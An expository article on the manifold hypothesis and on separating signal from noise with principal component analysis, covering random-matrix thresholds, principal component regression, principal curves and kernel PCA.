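# The manifold hypothesis and how to tell meaningful directions from noise

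## What the manifold hypothesis says and why it favours high-variance directions

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data with many measured variables, such as photographs, sound recordings and text, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Researchers in statistics and machine learning use it to explain why learning from such data is possible. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that a standard method of estimating a probability distribution needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the growth depends on the dimension of the surface instead.

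Many people draw a rule of thumb from the manifold hypothesis that directions in which the data vary a lot carry the meaning and the rest is noise. The rule depends on three further claims, each of which can be false even if the hypothesis is true.

### An image as a point in space

MNIST is a widely used collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. An image is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 axes, one per pixel. The number of axes is the *ambient dimension* of the data.

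A direction in this space is a way of changing an image. It consists of 784 numbers, one for how much each pixel brightens or darkens. The *variance along a direction* measures how much the images in the collection differ in that respect. To compute it for a direction v of length one, subtract the average image m from each image x, take the dot product of the result with v (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), square it, and average over all n images:

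variance along v = (1/n) × Σ [v · (x − m)]²

If the top-left pixel is black in every image, the variance along its axis is zero. A thicker pen stroke changes many pixels at once, and some people write more heavily than others, so a direction that thickens the strokes tends to have high variance.

### Manifolds, tangents and normals

A *manifold* is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat up close. The Earth's surface is the usual example. Its *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is two (latitude and longitude), although the Earth sits in three-dimensional space. Cayton's *Algorithms for manifold learning* (2005) gives the example of a curve that winds through three-dimensional space. The curve has no area or volume, and its intrinsic dimension is one because a single variable is enough to locate any point on it.

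The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* illustrates the same idea with a digit. Sliding the digit in an MNIST image up or down traces a path through the 784-dimensional space. The path is a manifold of intrinsic dimension one, because the digit's vertical position determines the whole image. The path is curved because a pixel brightens and then darkens each time a stroke passes over it.

Each point of the path has one *tangent direction*, the direction in which the image changes when the digit moves by a tiny amount. Pixels along one edge of each stroke brighten, pixels along the other edge darken, and the rest stay the same. The 783 directions perpendicular to the tangent direction are *normal directions*. Brightening a single pixel in an empty corner is one of them, since sliding the digit slightly doesn't change that pixel. It adds a speck beside the digit, which sliding the digit can never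 do. *Off-manifold* describes points that real data do not occupy, and directions that lead to such points.

Real digits differ in slant, thickness and shape as well as height, so a manifold containing them all would need more than one dimension. The hypothesis is that the number of dimensions is still far below 784.

### On the manifold, or near it

Cayton argues that "the dimensionality of many data sets is only artificially high", and he states the hypothesis in its strict form, treating the data points as samples from the manifold itself. In his example, a video of a person turning their head, each frame has many pixels, but a couple of quantities, such as the angle of rotation, determine what the frame looks like. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) gives a more technical version of the strict definition, in which the data belong to an unknown smooth manifold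 of finite extent.

Taken literally, the manifold hypothesis implies that the data distribution has no probability density in the ordinary sense, because it lies entirely on a low-dimensional surface, which has zero volume in the surrounding space. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point this out but keep the literal version as a useful, if slightly inaccurate, simplification.

Other definitions require only that data lie near a manifold. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) write that real-world data "are expected to concentrate in the vicinity of a manifold" of much lower dimension. A footnote adds that the probability should fall off sharply away from the "manifold", which may consist of several disconnected pieces with different intrinsic dimensions. A mathematician would hesitate to call that a manifold, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*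 (2025) notes that the field uses the word loosely.

Definitions of the manifold hypothesis differ in how close the data must be to the manifold. *An approach to Fisher-Rao metric for infinite dimensional non-parametric information geometry* (2025) requires almost all the probability to fall within a small distance of it. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) requires the average distance to be below a threshold, and interprets the hypothesis as an assumption that the data can be compressed without losing much.

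*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives a careful version of the hypothesis, that high-dimensional data "tend to lie in the vicinity of a ...". It measures nearness by the average squared distance from the data to the manifold, and considers only manifolds whose volume is below one limit and whose *reach* is above another. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A manifold with a large reach has no sharp bends, and parts that are far apart along it do not come close to each other.

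Without these limits, the hypothesis places almost no constraint on a finite data set. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if there is no limit on how much it bends. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, proved a stronger result: for any finite set of points and any table of distances between them, the points can be placed on a smooth two-dimensional surface so that the distances along it match the table as closely as we like. They build a network with a link for each pair of points, lay it out in three dimensions without crossings, and take the surface of a thin tube around it. For 100 points with a direct link between every pair, that surface has 4,851 handles (a doughnut has one). Requiring a surface to be low-dimensional and smooth therefore excludes no set of distances, so the hypothesis constrains real data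 only if the surface must also be reasonably simple.

### From the hypothesis to the rule of thumb

The reasoning that leads from the manifold hypothesis to a preference for high-variance directions has four steps:

1. The data lie near a low-dimensional surface.
2. They spread further along the surface than away from it.
3. Movement along the surface is what changes the meaning of the data for people.
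4. A model trained on the data uses those same directions.

Only the claim that the data lie near a surface belongs to the manifold hypothesis.

The claim that high-variance directions are the meaningful ones sounds like the manifold hypothesis restated, and people often treat it that way. *The data manifold*, a set of course notes from Bowdoin College, starts with points in three dimensions scattered around a plane, and proposes that the points really belong on the plane and the scatter is noise. Cayton reasons similarly when he introduces principal component analysis, the standard method of ranking directions by variance. He says that if the data lie on or close to a flat surface, the method allows one to "disregard the irrelevant features".

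Data can lie close to a surface and still scatter off it more than they spread along some directions within it. Suppose the surface is a flat ribbon, 10 units long and 0.1 wide, with points spread evenly over it. The variance along the length is 10²/12, about 8.3, and the variance across the width is 0.1²/12, about 0.0008. Now add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the width and 0.1 perpendicular to the ribbon. The data are still close to the ribbon, but the total variance is about 0.003 across the width and 0.01 in the perpendicular direction, so a ranking by variance puts pure noise above one of the ribbon's two real coordinates. The hypothesis, as usually worded, limits how far data stray from the surface but sets no minimum on how far they spread along it. The inference that high-variance directions are the meaningful ones therefore also requires noise that is small compared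 with the narrowest extent of the surface.

Curvature is another complication because the tangent directions of a curved manifold change from place to place, so "along the surface" has a definite meaning only close to a given point. Points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in every direction of the circle's plane, although the circle has only one intrinsic dimension. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, illustrate this with photographs of a car taken every five degrees around a full turn. Each photograph has 110,592 pixels, but the photographs differ only in camera angle. The 20 directions of highest variance account for only 91.5% of the total variance, and even the top three trace out a bent and twisted loop. Twenty is a tiny fraction of 110,592, which supports the hypothesis, but it is far more than the single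 dimension of camera angle.

Whether movement along the manifold is meaningful depends on what people count as meaning, so no geometric fact about the data can settle it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* describes movement along the manifold of faces as a change of expression or pose, while a random point elsewhere in the space looks like static. But "meaning" can refer to more than one thing. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues list the manifold hypothesis as one assumption, and the idea that different classes of object occupy different manifolds, with empty space between them, as another. They then assume that most tangent directions do not affect the class of an image, since a small shift, rotation or change of scale leaves a 4 a 4. So if meaning is the name of the digit, much of the movement along the manifold is irrelevant to it, even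 though a person can see that the digit has moved.

Variance can overstate or understate how meaningful a direction is. In photographs of price tags, lighting might account for most of the variance and the decimal point for almost none, but the decimal point matters much more to a shopper.

Training fixes how a model behaves on the data but leaves much of its behaviour elsewhere open. Suppose the data have two variables, a and b, where b is always zero, and a model must learn to output a. The functions "a" and "a + 1000b" both do this perfectly on the data, but the second changes by 1000 times any change in b, a direction in which the data have no variance. The *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives, gives the rate at which each output changes with each input. Its entry for b is 0 in the first model and 1000 in the second. The chapter *Autoencoders* likewise says that some learning algorithms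 produce a function that works correctly on the manifold but may behave strangely off it.

Some training methods do push a model towards the tangent directions. An *autoencoder* is a network that turns an input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Rifai and colleagues added a training penalty on the size of the code's Jacobian, to make the code change as little as possible when the input changes. The code must still change enough to rebuild the input, but only along directions that distinguish one training image from its neighbours, which are roughly the tangent directions. Bengio and colleagues report that the resulting codes are sensitive to only a small number of directions around each image, which they take as evidence that the network has found a low-dimensional manifold.

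Rifai and colleagues' next experiment is evidence against the simple reading of the fourth step. After finding the tangent directions, they trained a classifier with an extra penalty for reacting to them. In 2012 Bengio and colleagues listed its 0.81% error rate on MNIST as the best for a method with no built-in knowledge of images. The network's code was sensitive to movement along the manifold, but its final answer was trained not to be. Which directions a model "uses" therefore depends on the model, its training and which of its outputs one examines.

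### Latent variables and activations

A *latent variable* is a coordinate that a model infers or samples but that is not observed in the data, such as the camera angle in the car photographs when the model sees only pixels. Whiteley and colleagues model each measurement as a function of a latent variable plus random noise. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions and with enough measured variables, the data's coordinates along the highest-variance directions gather around a surface that may mirror the space of latent values. In their account, the manifold follows from a simple statistical model and does not have to be assumed. Image generators follow the same process, sampling latent variables and turning them into pictures.

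An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input. Like an image, it is a point in a space, so the concepts of variance, tangents and normals apply to activations too. The *activation manifold* is the set of activations a network produces on real inputs, treated as a manifold.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a prediction of the next token.

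A *sparse autoencoder* is an autoencoder trained to rebuild each token's activation as a sum of a few active directions from a learned dictionary, which may contain many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Bengio and colleagues described the geometry behind this for sparse coding, an older related method that works on raw inputs. In their account, the active directions at each point approximate the local tangent directions of the manifold, and different directions are active elsewhere. The method doesn't require these directions to have high variance over the whole data set, and a direction that is active on one token in ten thousand will usually have very little.

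Researchers also intervene on activations to find out which directions matter to a model's output. In *activation patching*, they replace part of an activation with its value from another input to see what changes in the output. In *steering*, they change an activation during a run, usually by adding a vector, to change the model's behaviour. Either intervention can put the model in a state that no real input would produce, where it may behave quite differently from how it does on ordinary text.

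## Principal component analysis and the cut-off between signal and noise

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an exact procedure for choosing high-variance directions. It fits a flat surface (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) to the data and ranks the directions within it by variance. People disagree about how many directions to keep and whether the discarded ones are useless.

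### Two derivations of the same directions

PCA starts from the *covariance matrix* C, a table with one row and one column per variable. The entry in row i and column j is the average, over the data, of (xᵢ − mᵢ)(xⱼ − mⱼ), where m is the average data point. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual variables. The variance along any direction v of length one follows from C:

variance along v = Σ vᵢ vⱼ Cᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j

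An *eigenvector* of C is a direction that multiplication by C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The stretch factor λ is its *eigenvalue*, and it equals the variance along v. With p variables, C has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any other direction is a mixture of them, with weights a₁ to aₚ whose squares add up to one, and the variance along it is

a₁²λ₁ + a₂²λ₂ + … + aₚ²λₚ

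The variance along any direction is a weighted average of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one. The direction of maximum variance is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, called the first principal component. By the same argument, the direction of maximum variance perpendicular to it is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on.

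PCA also follows from a problem about compression. Replace each point x with the nearest point on a line that runs through m in direction v. The segment from m to x is the long side of a right-angled triangle. One short side runs along the line, and the other is the error made by the replacement. Applying Pythagoras to every point and averaging gives

total variance = variance along v + average squared error

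The total doesn't depend on v, so the line that captures the most variance also leaves the smallest error. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the same for any number of directions. If we keep only the top few directions, the average squared error is the sum of the eigenvalues we discard. The compression problem is the older of the two. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, traces it to Adcock, who in 1878 looked for the most probable straight line through a set of measured points.

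Neither derivation involves noise or meaning. In basic PCA, the analyst labels the small eigenvalues "noise" afterwards. A probabilistic version, covered in a later section, includes a noise term.

### Changing the units changes the ranking

Suppose a data set records people's heights and weights, with standard deviations of 7 centimetres and 12 kilograms. If height is in metres, its variance is 0.0049 and the variance of weight is 144, so the first principal component is almost purely weight. If height is in millimetres, its variance is 4,900 and the first component is almost purely height.

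The usual remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation, which gives them all a variance of one. This is also a choice of units, and it can magnify noise. In MNIST, a pixel near the corner that is dark except for stray specks in a handful of images would get the same variance as a pixel in the centre. Dividing the data along each principal component by the square root of its eigenvalue would give every direction a variance of one, so we could no longer rank them by variance. Cook points out that some designed experiments produce data like this from the start, because the experimenter sets the variables to be uncorrelated and equally spread.

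The ranking of principal components by variance depends on the units of the variables as well as the data. For separating signal from noise, the natural units are those in which the noise has the same variance in every variable, and the theory of the cut-off assumes this equal variance.

### The eigenvalues of pure noise

A popular way to choose the number of components is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order (a *scree plot*) and look for an "elbow" where the steep drop ends. Bandeira and colleagues show an idealised plot with an obvious elbow and a plot for MNIST, where the elbow is much harder to place.

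A scree plot can slope clearly downward even when the data are pure noise. Bandeira and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 500 independent noise variables, each with a variance of 1. All 500 eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix are therefore 1, but the sample eigenvalues ranged from about 0.09 to 2.91. Someone who saw only the scree plot might conclude that the data had a low-dimensional structure, since the top component has about 34 times the variance of the bottom one.

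The eigenvalues spread out because PCA chooses its directions after seeing the data. A sample of 1,000 gives a good estimate of the variance along a direction chosen in advance, with a standard error of about 0.045. But PCA searches a 500-dimensional space, and some direction in it will happen to fit the sample's random fluctuations.

Marchenko and Pastur worked out the shape of the spread in 1967. Let σ² be the noise variance and γ the number of variables divided by the number of samples. If γ is at most 1 and both numbers are large, the eigenvalues of pure noise fill the interval

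from σ²(1 − √γ)² to σ²(1 + √γ)²

This interval is the *Marchenko–Pastur bulk*. For σ² = 1, it runs from 0.086 to 2.914 when γ = 0.5, and from 0.81 to 1.21 when there are 100 samples per variable (γ = 0.01).

### When a real direction becomes visible

With one real direction added to the noise, each sample is noise of variance 1 plus a random multiple of a fixed direction u, and the multiple has variance β. The true variance is 1 + β along u and 1 in every perpendicular direction.

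An eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if β exceeds a threshold. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, credit Baik, Ben Arous and Péché with discovering this for complex-valued data, and Baik and Silverstein with the result used here. With noise variance 1, this *Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold* is β = √γ. The largest eigenvalue converges to (1 + β)(1 + γ/β) if β is above the threshold, and to the edge of the bulk, as it would without u, if β is below it.

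Bandeira and colleagues sketch why there is a threshold. Let λ₁ to λₚ be the eigenvalues of the noise alone. Because u has no special relation to the noise, it is spread evenly over the noise's eigenvectors, and a separate eigenvalue λ above the bulk must satisfy

average of λᵢ / (λ − λᵢ) = 1/β

The left side is tiny when λ is far above the bulk and grows as λ falls towards it, reaching its maximum of 1/√γ at the edge. When β is small enough, the right side exceeds this maximum, so no λ outside the bulk solves the equation. For γ = 0.5 the maximum is about 1.41. A direction with β = 0.5 would need the left side to equal 2, which is impossible. A direction with β = 2 needs it to equal 0.5, which happens at λ = 3.75.

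A visible eigenvalue doesn't mean that PCA has found the right direction. The squared cosine of the angle between the first principal component and u is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, give its limiting value above the threshold as (1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β). For half as many variables as samples, the formulas give:

| Extra variance β | True variance along u | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine with u |
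|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.91 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 11 | 11.55 | 0.95 |

With β = 2, the first component is about 33 degrees away from the true direction u, and its eigenvalue overstates the true variance by a quarter. With β = 0.5, u has 50% more variance than any direction perpendicular to it, but the first component is unrelated to u. Detecting u with PCA would take more than 2,000 samples of the 500 variables, because √(500/n), where n is the number of samples, has to fall below 0.5. Sakuma and Valeau note that the threshold disappears when the samples vastly outnumber the variables.

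PCA can miss a direction that is easy to find another way. In the simulation by Bandeira and colleagues with β = 0.5, the hidden direction was the first variable, which had a variance of 1.5 while the other 499 variables had a variance of 1. The standard error was about 0.045 for each of those 499, so the first variable would stand out in a list of the individual variances. PCA misses it because it searches all combinations of variables, and some meaningless combination reaches a variance of 2.91 by chance.

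Feldman and colleagues study the general version of this problem. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, no method can reliably detect or estimate it below the threshold. If u involves only a few of the variables, other methods can succeed below the threshold. One of them sets the small entries of the covariance matrix to zero before looking for eigenvectors, and it works when the number of variables involved is at most a constant times the square root of the number of samples. So a direction that PCA fails to detect may still be real structure.

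### The Gavish–Donoho threshold

*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) shows that the edge of the bulk is the wrong place to cut if the aim is to remove noise from the data, even though pure noise rarely produces values above it.

They consider a table of data that is the sum of a simple signal (one built from a few directions) and noise of equal variance σ² in every entry. They look for the cut-off that brings the cleaned table closest to the signal. Their rule uses *singular values*, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues multiplied by √n, where n is the number of samples. For a square table, the best cut-off is

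(4/√3) × √n × σ, or about 2.309 √n σ

For an n × n table whose noise has standard deviation σ, the bulk of singular values produced by noise ends at 2√n σ. If σ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho recommend a cut-off of 2.858 times the median singular value, and they give other constants for tables that aren't square. Nearly all of the singular values come from noise, so the median can be used to estimate the noise level.

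With half as many variables as samples, the constant for known noise is 1.979, which corresponds to an eigenvalue cut-off of 3.91. The direction with extra variance 2 has an eigenvalue of 3.75, so the rule deletes it even though it is real and clearly visible above the bulk.

Dropping the direction is correct for the stated aim. In units where the noise variance is 1, Gavish and Donoho's error formula gives an average squared error of 2 per sample if we drop the direction and 2.25 if we keep it. Keeping it recovers part of the signal, but the estimated direction is 33 degrees off and also adds noise. Keeping a direction that is barely above the bulk is much worse, and in a square table it gives about five times the error of dropping it.

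Gavish and Donoho also discuss rules that shrink a component instead of keeping it unchanged or deleting it. Their formulas for the angles imply that, in this example, shrinking the component to 47% of its size would cut the error to about 1.18, lower than with either alternative. Labeling a direction as either signal or noise works poorly when it contains both.

These results assume large tables and a signal made of few directions. Gavish and Donoho's simulations suggest the formulas work reasonably well for fairly small tables, but less well when the number of true directions is not small compared with the size of the table, such as 4 directions in a 50 by 50 table.

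### Uneven noise

The Marchenko–Pastur law in this form requires uncorrelated noise with the same variance in every entry. Suppose that one of the 500 variables comes from a faulty sensor, so that its noise variance is 5 while the others have 1. The covariance matrix is then identical to that of a real signal with β = 4 along that variable. The formula gives an eigenvalue of 5 × 1.125, or about 5.6, which is far above the bulk and also above Gavish and Donoho's cut-off. Because the covariance matrices are identical, telling the faulty sensor from a real signal takes outside knowledge about the measurements.

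*Blind Noise Equalization for Large Data Matrices under General Variance Profiles* (2026) gives a more elaborate example, in which the noise level varies across both rows and columns. The bulk of the noise eigenvalues extends to more than three times the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The noisiest rows and columns also produce separate large eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue in the data comes from noise.

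Practitioners in several fields have run into similar problems:

- In magnetic resonance imaging, a common denoising method uses the Marchenko–Pastur law to decide how many components to keep. *BM4D-PC* (2025) warns that this becomes unreliable when the noise in neighbouring parts of the image is correlated.
- In electron microscopy, a change in the beam current or the detector's response during a scan adds components that have nothing to do with the specimen. *Optimal principal component Analysis of STEM XEDS spectrum images* (2019) notes that the number of components can also come out too low, because some real ones have about as little variance as the noise.

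Several methods partly solve this problem. If the noise level of each variable is known, one can rescale the variables to equalise it. Bandeira and colleagues describe another method, which shuffles each variable's values among the samples. Shuffling destroys the relationships between variables but keeps their individual variances. An eigenvalue then counts as signal only if it exceeds those of the shuffled data. This would correctly reject the faulty sensor, but it would also reject a real signal confined to one variable. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) extends the threshold to correlated noise of unknown structure, provided the noise's singular values stay within a bounded range as the table grows.

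### Spectra with no gap

All of these rules work best when a few large eigenvalues are clearly separated from the rest. In such cases, different rules can agree. For example, *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) finds that the elbow rule and Gavish and Donoho's threshold both keep two components on a data set of fossil teeth.

Often the eigenvalues decline smoothly. *Functional Renormalization Group Approach for Signal Detection* (2022) argues that nearly continuous spectra are much more common than ones with a clean gap, and that the cut-off is then arbitrary. The lack of a gap also makes the directions unreliable. If two eigenvalues are equal, the data has the same variance in every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors, as with the points spread evenly around a circle in the previous section, so PCA can't single one out. If the two are merely close, a slightly different sample can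 swap or mix their eigenvectors. *Localized Sparse Principal Component Analysis of Multivariate Time Series in Frequency Domain* (2024) reports this problem in recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The top d directions can be estimated reliably only if the d-th eigenvalue is sufficiently larger than the next one, and at many frequencies it isn't.

Another weakness of PCA, according to *Data-Driven Stellar Spectral Modelling with GSPICE* (2025), is that it can ignore features that few of the stars in the data have. Suppose that one sample in a thousand has a feature that shifts it by ten noise standard deviations in some direction. The feature is obvious in that sample, but it adds only 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 to the variance along that direction. With half as many variables as samples, that is far below the threshold of 0.71.

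### Low-variance components that predict well

Even a perfect cut between signal and noise would not settle whether the high-variance signal is the useful part. Statisticians have debated this for decades in regression, which predicts a response from several variables. *Principal component regression* replaces the variables with their principal components and predicts from those.

Two variables are enough to show the problem. Let each have a variance of 1 and let their correlation be 0.99. The covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two variables (each divided by √2), with eigenvalues

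1 + 0.99 = 1.99 and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01

The sum of the two variables accounts for 99.5% of the total variance and their difference for 0.5%. Any rule based on the share of variance would keep the sum and drop the difference. If the response equals the difference, the sum has zero correlation with it, while the dropped difference predicts it perfectly.

Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, found real cases of this. He was responding to textbooks and articles that recommended keeping components with large variances and rejecting the rest. Early users of the method had decided differently, by testing how strongly each component was associated with the response. Jolliffe took three examples from published work and added one of his own:

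| What the data were for | Number of variables | Low-variance component that mattered | Its share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem in chemical engineering | 9 | Eighth | 0.06% |
| Predicting the date the monsoon begins | 10 | Tenth | Under 1% |
| A problem in economics | 6 | Fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Predicting the height of the cloud base | 3 | Third | 0.4% |

In the monsoon study, the eighth component was the most important, followed by the second and then the tenth, so a component's importance had little to do with its rank.

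Jolliffe's own example, predicting the height of the cloud base, has a physical explanation. Airports need to know how high the lowest clouds are, and this height depends on humidity near the ground. One measure of humidity is the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. Temperature and dew point rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. Jolliffe tested this on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, with sea-surface temperature as a third variable. The last component, which was approximately the difference between temperature and dew point, accounted for 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

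Jolliffe suspected that such cases were common, but his four examples don't show how often they occur, because he went looking for them. In the best-known earlier examples, only the components with the most variance mattered. These were the first three of five in Kendall's example and the first six of thirteen in Jeffers's, though a later analysis of Jeffers's data also found a use for the seventh, eighth and twelfth.

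Dropping low-variance components can be reasonable because their effects are hard to estimate. The standard error of a component's estimated effect on the response is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the component's variance. For the two variables with correlation 0.99, the standard error is about 14 times larger for the difference than for the sum. Measurement error makes this worse. If each variable also contains independent measurement error with a variance of 0.01, then half of the variance along the difference is error, against about 0.5% along the sum. With few samples or poor instruments, it can be better to leave out a relevant component than to estimate its effect badly. This argument weakens as the data improve.

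### The case for the leading components

Mosteller and Tukey defended using the leading components in a 1977 textbook. As Cook recounts, they wanted to choose combinations of variables likely to help predict a response not yet specified. They admitted that a malicious person who knew the choice could always invent a response that made it look foolish. They did not believe nature worked that way, and borrowed Einstein's description of it as "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe replied that one can find examples of nature being downright mean "without too much effort". Cox had already objected in 1968 that there is no logical reason why the response should not be closely tied to the least important component.

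Both sides have a point. In *Comment*, a response to Cook's article, Li (2007) estimated how often the first principal component is more strongly correlated with the response than the second. He simulated two variables with a randomly chosen covariance matrix, and a response that depended on them through randomly chosen effects unrelated to the covariance. The first component had the higher correlation about 65% of the time under one way of choosing the covariance matrix and 73.5% under another.

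A component's squared correlation with the response is proportional to λb², where λ is the component's variance and b is the effect on the response of moving one unit along the component. If b has no tendency to be larger or smaller for high-variance components, those components therefore tend to correlate more strongly with the response. For the two variables with correlation 0.99, the difference correlates more strongly with the response than the sum does only if its effect is more than 14 times larger. If both effects are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centered at zero, that happens about 4.5% of the time.

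Li presented the general claim as a conjecture. Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, gave a probabilistic explanation of it for linear regression. *Predictive power of principal components for single-index model and sufficient dimension reduction* extended the result to models in which the response is a curved function of one combination of the variables. Jones and Artemiou (2018), in *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors*, extended it to variables with infinitely many dimensions, such as whole curves.

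These theorems support Mosteller and Tukey as long as the response has no particular relation to the way the variables vary together. The cloud base violates that condition because it depends on the small gap between temperature and dew point, which are strongly correlated. Similarly, a company's revenue and costs tend to grow together, but its owners care about the difference. When people measure two similar things to compare them, the useful direction usually has low variance.

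Li also stressed that the first component's advantage is modest. With more than two variables, he expected that its chance of being the best predictor would not be drastically higher than that of a component picked at random. He concluded that using the response to choose directions still gives a substantial gain.

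## Extending principal component analysis to curved data

If points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is added to both coordinates, the variance is the same in every direction, 0.5 from the circle plus 0.0025 from the noise. PCA therefore finds two equally strong directions. Keeping only the horizontal one discards half the variance and puts the top of the circle on the same spot as the bottom.

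One coordinate, the angle, is still enough to locate every point to within the noise. Replacing each point with the nearest point on the circle gives an average squared error of about 0.0025, or 0.25% of the total variance.

PCA ranks its directions, finds the same answer every time unless two eigenvalues are equal, and rebuilds each data point from its coordinates. Several methods adapt PCA to curved data, but none does all three as well.

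### Principal curves

A *principal curve* passes through the middle of the data. Each of its points is the average of all the data points that are closer to it than to any other point on the curve. Hastie developed the idea in a 1984 thesis, and the chapter *The Principal Curve and Surface models* gives an algorithm for finding such a curve:

1. Start with the line along the first principal component.
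2. For each data point, find the nearest point on the curve.
3. Move each point of the curve to the average of the data points that project onto it or close to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average squared distance from the data to the curve stops falling.

The chapter tests this on 100 points around a circle of radius 5, with a noise variance of 1. The root-mean-square distance from the points to the curve fell from 3.43 for the starting line to 1.60 after eight rounds, then to 0.97 when the program narrowed the window over which it averaged neighbouring points.

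Principal curves split the variance of the data into two parts, as PCA does. If each data point is matched to its nearest point on the curve, the total variance equals the variance of those nearest points plus the average squared distance from the data to the curve. For points on the unit circle with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each coordinate, the two parts are roughly 1.0025 and 0.0025.

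The fitted curve is slightly too large. Noise along the tangent moves a point in a straight line while the circle bends away, so the point ends up outside the circle. The average radius at each angle is therefore about 1 + 0.05²/2 = 1.00125. This bias is small here but grows with the noise and the curvature.

A more serious problem is that several curves can satisfy the definition. Every straight line through the centre of the noisy circle is also a principal curve, because the circle is symmetric and the points above and below the line average out to a point on it. With unlimited data, the algorithm would never leave its starting line. In the test with 100 points, it moved because the sample happened to be uneven.

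*Learning and Design of Principal Curves* (Kégl, Krzyzak and colleagues, 2000) pointed out that nobody had proved that Hastie's curves exist, except for a few special distributions. It redefined a principal curve as a curve of at most a given length L that minimises the average squared distance to the data. Such a curve always exists if the data have finite variance, but there may be several. The limit on length is necessary because an unrestricted curve can pass through every point. The theory gives little guidance on choosing L.

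They tested a practical version on noisy unit circles, with 10 to 10,000 points and noise standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.4. The fit improved with more data and less noise. However, they started the algorithm from a triangle inside the circle, so it began with a closed loop. In other tests they started from the first principal component, and the algorithm failed when the true curve was a spiral with too many turns.

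*Principal Curves In Metric Spaces And The Space Of Probability Measures* (2025) replaces the limit on length with a penalty for length, and proves that there can still be more than one best curve. It concludes that we have to accept each of the best curves as an estimate of the data's one-dimensional structure.

*Principal Sub-manifolds* (Yao and Pham, 2018) extends the idea to more dimensions, for data on a known curved space. For example, if we mark k points on a flat object and ignore its position, size and rotation, its shape is a point in a curved space of 2k − 4 dimensions. The method starts at the centre of the data and grows a surface outward in all directions, guided by the leading eigenvectors of the local covariance matrix. In flat space it gives the ordinary principal components. It needs a centre to start from, and points spread evenly around a circle have none, since no position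 on the circle is more central than another.

Girard and Iovleff (2011), in *Auto-associative models, nonlinear Principal component analysis, manifolds and projection pursuit*, stay closer to PCA. They project the data onto a direction, fit a curve that predicts the other coordinates from that projection, subtract the prediction, and repeat on what is left. The share of variance explained never falls as dimensions are added, so the usual PCA plots still work. The method handles a half circle well because each horizontal position has only one height. On a full circle, the heights of the upper and lower points average out, so the fitted curve is a flat line, no better than PCA.

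### Kernel PCA

*Kernel PCA* replaces each point with a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of its coordinates, and runs ordinary PCA on the lists. A straight direction among the features can describe a curved pattern in the original data.

PCA can be computed from just the dot products between pairs of data points, without writing out their features. A *kernel* is a formula that gives these dot products directly. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/(2s²)), corresponds to an infinitely long list of features, and its width s sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar.

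Kernel PCA can rank a useful direction last. For example, no straight direction in the plane separates two circles with the same centre, radii of 1 and 2, and equal numbers of points. With the features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂², the squared radius, x₁² + x₂², separates them perfectly. But its component comes last of the three, with a variance of 1.125 against 2.125 for each of the others.

On a single circle without noise, kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel finds the components cos θ and sin θ, then cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on in pairs with equal variance, rather than the angle θ itself. With a kernel width of s = 1, the first two components have 39% of the variance each and the next two have 9% each. With s = 0.2, the first four have between 8% and 9% each, and a cut-off would keep many more components. The number of dimensions the data seem to have therefore depends on the kernel width.

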